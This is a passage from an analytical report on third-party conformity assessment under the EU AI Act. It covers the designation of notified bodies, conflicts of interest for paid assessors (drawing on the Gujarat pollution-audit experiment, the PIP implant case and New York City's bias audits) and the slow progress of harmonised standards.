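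Manufacturers lack skills too. RAPS is a society for people who work on the regulation of health products. Its *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a RAPS conference in Barcelona urged these professionals to learn more about AI. Many of them prepare the files that notified bodies review, and a poor file takes longer to assess, so training for manufacturers could free some of the assessors' time.

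The evidence suggests that the EU has some people who can assess medical AI, but there is much weaker evidence that it has people who can assess biometric systems. None of these figures shows how many people could carry out a complete assessment under Annex VII.

### Where designation stood in late 2026

The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all bodies notified under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 35*. The list belongs in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies under all EU product laws. A body keeps the same identification number under every law. BSI's Dutch notified body, for instance, has the number 2797 in Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), but that number does not show that a state has designated it for the AI Act.

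In May 2026, Team-NB expected that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt rules for them. If that is right, probably few or no bodies had been notified under the AI Act by the end of 2026. Some countries may be quicker than Team-NB expected, since the EU adopted its part of the rules, including the list of codes, in July.

Member states have chosen different arrangements. The overview of national authorities by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) describes Cyprus as centralised, with the Commissioner of Communications serving as notifying authority, market surveillance authority and single point of contact. Finland has divided the work among several authorities. A central authority can gather its few AI specialists in one place, while separate authorities know more about the products they already supervise.

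Germany's implementing law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), came almost a year late. It dates from 22 July 2026 and took effect a week later. The law made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the market surveillance authority for the AI Act, as the regulator announced that day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The regulator also became the single point of contact and receives complaints.

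Designating assessors is a separate task. Before the law passed, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page said that Germany would use the notifying authorities it already had for medical devices, radio equipment and other products, unless the new government or parliament decided otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur had this role only for radio equipment. Existing authorities know the applicants and have procedures, but each now needs staff who can judge AI expertise.

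Germany's TÜV association welcomed the decision to concentrate market surveillance in one agency. In a press release republished in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), it also called on Germany to set up procedures for designating assessors quickly. Faster designation would benefit the association's members as well as the providers who need a certificate.

### Team-NB's warnings

By October 2025, Team-NB sounded less confident than it had in April. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could weaken enforcement and delay new products. It worried that unclear rules would lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which would need extra rounds of review. It also feared that very detailed qualification requirements would force its members to hire many more specialists, and suggested that they be compensated for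 the rising costs.

In its May 2026 warning, Team-NB objected that the one-year postponement for medical devices, to August 2028, did not make up for almost two years with little progress on designating the bodies that would assess them. If procedures began in early 2027, there would be less than two years for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to then assess the devices. Late standards would make each assessment more complicated. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks towards the end of this period and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices".

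Team-NB's members, which include large certification companies such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV, would do the assessments and earn the fees. Because BSI is a member, its warnings are not fully independent of Team-NB's. The members gain if authorities approve them easily, pay part of their costs and ask for fewer specialists. But they have no reason to want the scheme to fail, because they earn nothing from assessments they are not allowed to carry out.

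The complaint about late national rules is easy to verify, for example in Germany. Team-NB's prediction of failure is less certain because it depends on how many manufacturers apply at the last moment. Team-NB also made it before legislators adopted the final amendment, which gives existing notified bodies some help.

The timetable is tighter for biometric systems, whose duties begin eight months earlier, in December 2027. If designation starts in early 2027, authorities and notified bodies will have less than a year. If the standards are still missing by then, the stadium software company could need a certificate that nobody is yet allowed to issue.

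### A single application for existing notified bodies

Notified bodies for medical devices had hoped to avoid a completely new designation. In April 2025, their association, Team-NB, argued that authorities should extend existing designations to cover the AI requirements, for instance by widening the codes for medical software. It expected a full designation under the AI Act to take much longer.

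The 2026 amendment gives them part of what they wanted. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a body designated under one of the product laws in Section A may also assess the AI in products covered by that law. The authority must have checked the body's independence, competence and AI staff as part of that designation. The body must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

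The amendment introduces a single procedure for that application. A body can submit one application to the authority that already handles its product designation, unless the state has chosen another authority for the AI Act. The body can reuse its existing documents and certificates. If it is designated under several product laws, such as those for medical devices and radio equipment, it needs to apply only once for the AI Act. New organisations can also use the procedure to apply under a product law and the AI Act together.

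This should save a good deal of paperwork. An authority that has already examined a body's legal status, insurance and confidentiality rules has little reason to do so again. It can concentrate on whether the body has people who understand AI.

But the single procedure is available only where the product law provides for it. Otherwise, the body has to apply separately, although it can reuse its documents. The procedure also does not help a laboratory that specialises in face recognition and does not want to assess lifts or medical devices. Nor does it increase the number of qualified assessors, and the authority should refuse a body that has no statistician.

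The temporary power to assess AI in products may also expire before any manufacturer is obliged to use it. In a recital to the amendment, the European Union describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which means until late January 2028, but the duties for AI in products begin only in August 2028. If the power does end in January, it will help only manufacturers that seek an assessment early. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but does not state that the power ends then, so a body that has applied may be able to continue while it waits for a decision. If it cannot, a body that applies in January 2028 will have about six months to obtain its designation before the duties begin, and its clients' devices will have to wait until it is designated.

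### Evaluators without licences

A legislator could avoid this queue by letting anyone evaluate AI systems. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

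Under such a scheme, a university group or a new company could start work immediately, without insurance, accreditation or a decision from an authority. This helps because the best evaluators in the field may be a few researchers who would never set up a certification business. It also prevents established certification companies from using the approval process to keep out competitors.

The disadvantage is that someone else has to judge whether the evaluator is any good. A company that wants a favourable report can look for an evaluator with low standards, and a regulator or customer may not notice. How much this matters depends on how the report is used. A notified body's certificate allows a provider to sell its system, so the EU has a strong reason to control who can issue one. If a report only informs the public or a regulator, a bad one does less damage, provided someone competent reads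 it.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, but auditors need no licence. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor. Licences alone would not have solved the problem, because the law also did not clearly define which tools it covered.

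## Keeping a paid assessor independent

The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but a provider chooses its notified body, pays the fee and can take its next system to a different body. This gives even a body with excellent staff a reason to be lenient.

Suppose the company that sells the stadium face-recognition software has tested it on 2,000 faces, of which only 60 belong to older women with dark skin. The error rate for this group looks acceptable, but 60 faces are too few to be sure. The assessor can ask for another test, which might delay the sale by two months, or accept the result and note that the sample was small. Either decision is defensible. But if the assessor always asks for more tests, the company may choose a different body next time, so standards can fall without anybody lying or taking a bribe.

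Competition on price adds to the problem. A body that tests thoroughly needs more assessor-days than one that mostly accepts the provider's documents, so it has to charge more. A certificate from either body allows the provider to sell its system, so the provider has little reason to pay for the more thorough assessment.

Other pressures help keep a paid assessor independent. A body that approves bad systems can lose its designation, and a large certification company has a reputation to protect. Under the Act, notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse an approval, which makes it harder for a provider to try one after another. A shortage of assessors might even help, because a body with a long waiting list doesn't need to please any particular client. The best evidence on how these opposing pressures balance comes from pollution audits in India.

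### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants hire and pay a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

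Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed scheme and left 240 in the old one. The reform ran for two years and had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
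- **Pooled fees.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

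Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants in the old scheme. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

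The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both schemes at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors in the reformed scheme reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

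Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed what plants did mainly where they expected a serious penalty. The regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

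The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The colleges might also have started to collude with the auditors over a period longer than two years. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit at all, and the reform did not clearly change that share.

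### What carries over to AI

Notified bodies that assess AI depend on their clients for income, as Gujarat's auditors did, so they face the same basic incentive. The experiment suggests that certification and rotation rules aren't enough to protect an assessor's judgement when the client controls the money. Large notified bodies may have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's small audit firms did, so the share of false reports in Gujarat can't be used to predict the share in Europe.

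Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, two people using the same instruments at the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law set the emissions limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. If the provider keeps an exact copy of its face-recognition software, a second assessor can run the same images through it and should get the same error rate. This is easier than rechecking a chimney, because emissions vary from day to day.

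But an assessor also has to judge whether those images were a fair test, whether the training data were suitable and whether a security guard could realistically overrule the software. Two honest assessors might disagree about any of these. If they did, a repeat check would not show which of them was biased, and a bonus for agreement would encourage assessors to give the verdict they expected from their colleagues.

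An authority could still look for suspicious patterns. The misreporting by Gujarat's auditors was visible because so many of their readings lay just under the limit. For AI, similar signs would be error rates that cluster just inside a threshold, or a notified body that almost never refuses a certificate. This only works with clear thresholds and enough assessments to compare.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study, and more firms wanted to join the reformed scheme than it needed. The EU, however, may have only one or two notified bodies to choose from for some types of AI.

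### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP itself had appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017).

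TÜV Rheinland had to assess that system, examine the design file for the implants and return for periodic inspections. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or have any implants inspected, and it missed the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed after the French authorities exposed PIP. The company was insolvent by then, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), so she claimed damages from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. The law firm CMS (2017) reports that a court in Frankenthal rejected her claim in 2013, finding that TÜV Rheinland had not violated its duty of care. An appeal court agreed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then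 asked the EU court what the notified body's duties were.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court considered that the notified body's role exists to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later.

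French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable whether or not PIP had deceived it (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in July 2015 and dismissed the claims of foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*). France's highest court set the appeal ruling aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

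None of this proves that the fee influenced TÜV Rheinland. PIP deliberately deceived its assessor, and the rules required little that would have exposed the fraud. A salaried government inspector who announced each visit and never looked at the invoices would probably have missed it too. The fee matters less directly, because a body that competes for clients has little reason to do more than the rules require.

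An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version of a model and selling another. An assessor could detect this by getting a copy from a customer and comparing it with the submitted version. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which came after the scandal, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

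### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, on bias audits of hiring tools, is probably the closest precedent for paid assessment of AI. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Employers must renew the audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The required test is narrow. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but this law sets no minimum, so it would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

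Few audits have appeared. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, so two companies with the same software can reach different answers.

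Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Some auditors used artificial data, including randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

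On the other hand, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors did not hide every bad result. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because a low ratio carried no automatic penalty and employers with the worst results may have published nothing.

Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on data and responsible AI, which could be more profitable than the audit. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and called it independent. One auditor said it would be easy to "pick rows that would give stellar results", but that they would not do so. To do a better audit, the same auditor needed to work closely with clients on how they managed their data.

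The audits received little scrutiny from the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency.

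The 17 potential problems included doubts about the auditors' independence, the quality of the audits, their data and methods, and whether companies had published them properly. Timko and Schmidt report this in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells such audits. The agency blamed limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect the agency to enforce more aggressively in general.

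Many of the law's problems would have remained even if every auditor had been completely independent:

| Problem | Type of failure | Would a fully independent auditor have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers used their own departments as auditors | Independence | Yes |
| Auditors sold other services to the companies they audited | Independence | Yes |
| The test covered only sex and race and had no pass mark | Scope | No |
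| Employers decided whether the law applied to them | Scope | No |
| Software vendors had no duty to give auditors data | Scope | No |
| The city overlooked potential violations in published audits | Enforcement | No |

The EU's scheme avoids some of these problems because notified bodies can demand data and refuse a certificate. But this power also makes the conflict of interest more serious, since a provider that needs a certificate can gain access to the market through a lenient notified body. A New York employer gains little from a lenient auditor because it can use the tool whatever the result.

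### What the remedies would cost

Only the Gujarat experiment supplies actual costs. For AI, the following comparison is a rough judgement:

| Remedy | Cost in money | Cost in assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of results | A public register and a few staff | A few hours per assessment |
| Assignment by an authority | Staff to match assessors with providers | Little extra time, but several bodies must be qualified for each type of AI |
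| Pooled fees | A levy on providers, probably with higher fees | None directly |
| Repeat checks | A second fee for each system in the sample | A fifth more work if assessors fully repeat one assessment in five |
| Liability | Insurance and legal costs | More time per assessment, and possibly fewer bodies |
| Public testing centres | Salaries and equipment from public funds | Specialists whom notified bodies also want to hire |

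Publication is the cheapest safeguard. New York's rule was badly designed, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding audits on scattered company websites. Even so, publication let outsiders do some of the city's work. The 32 companies that the agency reviewed came from lists by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register. In the EU, a register could also show how often each notified body refuses a certificate. Providers would object to publishing technical details, but a summary of the tests and results need not reveal trade secrets.

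Assigning assessors and pooling their fees work best together. If an authority assigns the assessor but lets the fee fall too low, the assessor can't afford to do the work. A higher fee without checks is no better, because the assessor can keep the extra money and write the same report. In Gujarat, the flat fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the full cost of the reform, including repeat checks and new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant, and the benefits at about $7,300.

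For AI, random assignment every year would waste assessor-days, because each new team would have to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets with this problem. The EU would also have to amend Annex VII to allow random assignment, because it lets providers choose their notified body. Random assignment also wouldn't work for a type of AI that only one body is qualified to assess.

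Repeat checks take the most assessor time. Suppose notified bodies carry out 100 assessments a year, each taking 40 assessor-days. Having a second team repeat 20 of them in full would take another 800 days. Rerunning only the main tests, at five days per assessment, would take 100 days. These reruns would detect invented or selectively reported results, but not a lenient judgement about the data.

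Liability costs the public little, but it works slowly. The PIP victims spent years in court, and judges in different countries disagreed. A job applicant harmed by a biased tool would find it even harder to prove that a careless assessor was responsible. A greater risk of lawsuits might make assessors more careful, but it could also lead them to spend time on defensive paperwork or push small bodies out of the market.

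Public testing centres, which the Commission suggested in 2020, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. They could face political pressure instead, for example to approve a product from an important national company. If they carried out every assessment, they would also need to hire many of the specialists who now work for notified bodies, probably at lower salaries. A small centre that only did repeat checks would need far fewer people. The engineering colleges did these checks in Gujarat, and because they could not also audit the plants they checked, they did not risk losing them as clients.

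## Fixing the criteria to assess against

A repeat check can expose a lenient assessor only if both assessors apply the same criteria, and the AI Act mostly leaves these open. It requires "sufficiently representative" data and "an appropriate level of accuracy", but nobody can test for either until someone chooses a measure and sets a limit. *Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach* (Thelisson and Verma, 2024) points out the same gap in a draft of the Act, which required "suitable" risk management measures but left it to later standards to define "suitable".

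The legislators deliberately kept the requirements general. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. One sentence about accuracy can therefore cover both tumour detection and exam marking, but an assessor can't tell from that sentence alone whether a system passes.

### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass or fail

Suppose 40,000 people come to a football match, ten of them banned fans, and the stadium's face-recognition software checks everyone at the gates. The company can make the software more or less sensitive:

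| Setting | Innocent visitors flagged | Banned fans missed | Visitors judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 40 | 1 | 99.898% |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 99.980% |
| Switched off | 0 | 10 | 99.975% |

Accuracy, measured as the share of visitors judged correctly, is useless here. Almost nobody is banned, so software that is switched off scores higher than software on the sensitive setting. An assessor needs at least two figures: the share of innocent visitors the software flags and the share of banned fans it misses.

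Each figure then needs a limit. Suppose the criteria allow the software to flag at most 0.05% of innocent visitors, or about 20 per match, and to miss at most 20% of banned fans. They also require that no group's rate of false alerts be more than double the overall rate. A large enough test finds that the software flags 0.04% of innocent visitors and misses 15% of banned fans, so it meets the first two limits. But it fails the third, because it flags 0.12% of innocent older women with dark skin, three times the overall rate.

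A statistician can settle some of these choices but not others:

| Choice | Technical or value judgement? |
|---|---|
| Counting errors per visitor and not per camera image | Mostly technical |
| Testing with the cameras, light and crowds of a real gate | Mostly technical |
| Calculating the test's margin of error | Technical |
| Accepting 20 false alerts per match | Value judgement |
| Letting one banned fan in five get in | Value judgement |
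| Choosing which groups to compare | Value judgement, within discrimination law |
| Letting one group have twice the overall rate of false alerts | Value judgement |
| Deciding how much risk of approving bad software is acceptable | Value judgement |

The statistician can work out how many innocent people each setting would flag, but is no better qualified than anyone else to decide how many are too many. That decision also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Twenty false alerts might be tolerable if a steward only glances at a ticket, but not if the police search people.

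"Sufficiently representative" is ambiguous in a different way. Of the 2,000 faces in the company's test set, 60 (3%) are of older women with dark skin. If such women also make up 3% of the crowd, one assessor could reasonably approve the data because the proportions are right, and another could reasonably reject it because 60 faces are too few.

### Where the harmonised standards stand

Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning the Act's phrases into testable criteria. Their members are national standards bodies. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission asked them in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems. The topics requested include data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment.

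The European Parliament records that the standards organisations missed their first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. In its renewed request, the European Commission said the delay arose because the subject was technically complex and new, but it did not ask for any less. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the organisations' technical board decided in September 2025 to postpone any new AI proposals not directly linked to the request.

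The first standard from this work is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by late July. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it (Commission decision 2026/2274; Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). That is why some timelines give October as the publication date. The other standards were still in development in late October.

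EN 18286 applies to every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it corresponds to Article 17 of the Act. An assessor therefore can't use it to decide whether 0.04% is an acceptable rate of false alerts.

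EN 18286 was probably the easiest of the standards to write, because companies in many industries have had quality management standards for decades. Even so, the committee couldn't adopt an existing one. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aim were different. Since EN 18286 was probably the easiest to write, it is weak evidence against Cory's 2020 doubt that anyone could write criteria for AI, and the standards on data and accuracy will be a better test.

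### What a good standard has to do

The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. It described its criteria in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

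The choking cylinder for toys meets all of these criteria. An AI standard could meet them for a narrow use. For face-recognition software at stadium gates, for instance, it could specify the test images and how many errors to allow. But the same limit would make no sense for a hiring tool, so a standard meant for every sector will probably have to tell the provider how to choose a measure and justify a limit, without setting the limit. Two assessors could then agree that the provider had followed the standard but disagree about whether its limit was strict enough.

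The committee appears to have struggled with this. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The main problems they found included how detailed the technical requirements should be, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

The choice of methods is also limited. Thelisson and Verma report that the Commission's December 2022 draft request defined the state of the art as consolidated technology and scientific findings, a definition that excluded experimental research. This protects providers from tests that nobody has properly validated, but standards for newer systems, such as AI agents, may have few settled tests to include.

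### Assessing without a standard

If no standard covers a requirement, a notified body has to judge the system against the text of the Act. For the stadium software, it would first ask the company which measures and limits it chose, and why. It would then check whether these suit how the stadium will use the software, and look for comparable figures in research, international standards or competing products. Finally, it would decide whether the limits are strict enough and explain its decision well enough to defend it if the company appeals.

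A complete standard removes most of this work, so the assessor can concentrate on whether the company ran the right test correctly. Nobody knows how much time this would save. Suppose an assessment takes 40 assessor-days with standards, and settling the criteria without them adds three days for each of six requirements. The total without standards would be 58 days, so the same staff could do about 30% fewer assessments.

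The extra work should shrink as a notified body gains experience, because it can reuse the criteria from its first face-recognition assessment. But another body may have settled on different criteria. One might look only at the overall rate of false alerts while the other compares the rates for different groups. The stadium software would then pass only at the first body, and providers would soon learn to go there. The Act provides for a coordination group of notified bodies, which could agree on common criteria before the standards arrive.

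Missing standards create work for providers too. A company may in theory always use its own technical solution, but Berendt and colleagues note that the cost, paperwork and legal uncertainty usually lead companies to follow a standard if there is one. According to Thelisson and Verma, a company that doesn't follow the standard would have to show that its solution is at least equivalent, which is impossible while there is no standard.

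A standard can also be only partly usable. Under Article 43, if the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the provider of a biometric system needs a notified body only for the part that the restriction affects.

The Commission can fill the gap with common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any at that stage. It preferred to support the committee and mentioned guidance as a possible stopgap. Guidance could help assessors agree with one another, but it would carry no presumption of compliance.

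### Interim methods

Several groups have published methods that providers and assessors can use in the meantime. Researchers at Oxford and Bologna wrote one of the earliest, capAI, in 2022, when the Act was still a draft. It gives providers a list of questions for each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, and is mainly for internal review.

The Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a German research organisation, had published an assessment catalogue the year before. It covers areas such as fairness, reliability and transparency. For each one, the developer analyses the risk, sets targets that are measurable where possible, and documents how the system meets them. This gives an assessor an orderly argument to examine, but the developer still proposes the targets.

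MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the German government, developed a voluntary quality standard that breaks broad goals into smaller points an assessor can check. The standard is meant for systems below the Act's high-risk threshold. An assessor could use its methods for a high-risk system, but would have to consider whether they are strict enough.

CEN and CENELEC's own contribution is the technical report TR 17894, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reviews existing ways of assessing AI and looks for gaps in them. It discusses when an assessor may examine one representative AI system instead of several similar ones, which could save many assessor-days. It has about three pages on measures and metrics, and it lists the difficulty of making terms usable in an assessment as one of the remaining gaps. Following a technical report, like following guidance, creates no presumption of compliance.

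Spain has published guides based on its AI sandbox, a pilot programme in which companies work with authorities on applying the Act. The conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), covers how a provider chooses a procedure and the steps involved. Its examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that uses biometric recognition to record attendance at work. AESIA describes the guide as non-binding advice until the harmonised standards arrive, and planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

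These methods are most useful for organising an assessment. They help assessors remember all the relevant questions and providers prepare a complete file, which should save time. They are less useful for deciding borderline cases, because none of them can set a legally binding limit on false alerts.

There is also little evidence about how well these five methods work. Companies in the Spanish pilot helped to develop the guides, which suggests that providers can understand them, but their involvement did not test the results. No published trial of the methods seems to have compared two independent teams' verdicts on the same system. Without such a trial, there is no good estimate of how consistent the verdicts would be, or how many assessor-days each method takes.

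The raw agreement rate in a trial of this kind could mislead, because two teams would agree on many systems by chance. Suppose each team assesses the same 100 systems and approves 90. If they decided at random, they would both approve about 81 and both reject about one, so they would agree on about 82. Agreement on 85 would be only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The trial should also include some systems with known faults, since two teams can agree and both be wrong.

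### The objection to private standard-setting

If standards do set limits, private organisations will make many of the value judgements in the second table above. Berendt and colleagues consider this undemocratic. They argue that standards which decide how the law protects fundamental rights are close to being laws. They cite the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote of the draft Act that standardisation is arguably "where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". Civil society groups and academics can take part, but Berendt and colleagues find that they are generally underrepresented and often only observers. Large companies can more easily afford to send experts to years of technical meetings.

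Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman. It objected that the public can't find out whom the members of JTC 21 work for or read the minutes of its meetings, and claimed that big technology companies dominate the committee. It had also asked the Commission about the committee's February 2024 meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission (2025) answered that the national standards body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next one. The venue matters little because it doesn't show who influenced the text.

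In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that it is reasonable for companies to play a central part because writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and companies are the main users of standards. It added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that the Commission monitors the work and can refuse to have a standard cited. The EU also pays for other interests to take part, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions. This money covers standards of every kind.

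The Commission also cited a March 2025 survey of the committee's working groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim that companies dominate, but a headcount doesn't measure influence, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The complainants had asked for consultants to disclose their clients for this reason. The Commission admitted that it has no official statistics of its own and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

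Berendt and colleagues write that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, but the Commission points out that both can formally object once the Official Journal has cited one. These statements are compatible because the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so an objection can't force a withdrawal.

The dispute about secrecy is partly legal. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to the finished texts. The Commission argues that this does not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman noted that the Court has not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing them. In November 2026,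 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

More openness would let outsiders see who argued for a limit and why, and would take little of assessors' time. It would not give the committee a democratic mandate to decide how many innocent people a stadium may stop. But without a standard, the provider proposes that number and its notified body, often another private company, accepts or rejects it, usually in a confidential file. The committee's lack of a mandate is therefore a better argument for making public decisions about limits than for doing without standards.

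One solution would be for the committee to define how to measure false alerts and for a public authority to set the maximum for each use after a public debate. The Commission could set these limits through common specifications, but it would need people who understand stadiums, hospitals and hiring as well as statistics, and it would have to defend each number in public. It has said that it will reconsider common specifications if the finished standards are inadequate.

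## Examining the training and test data

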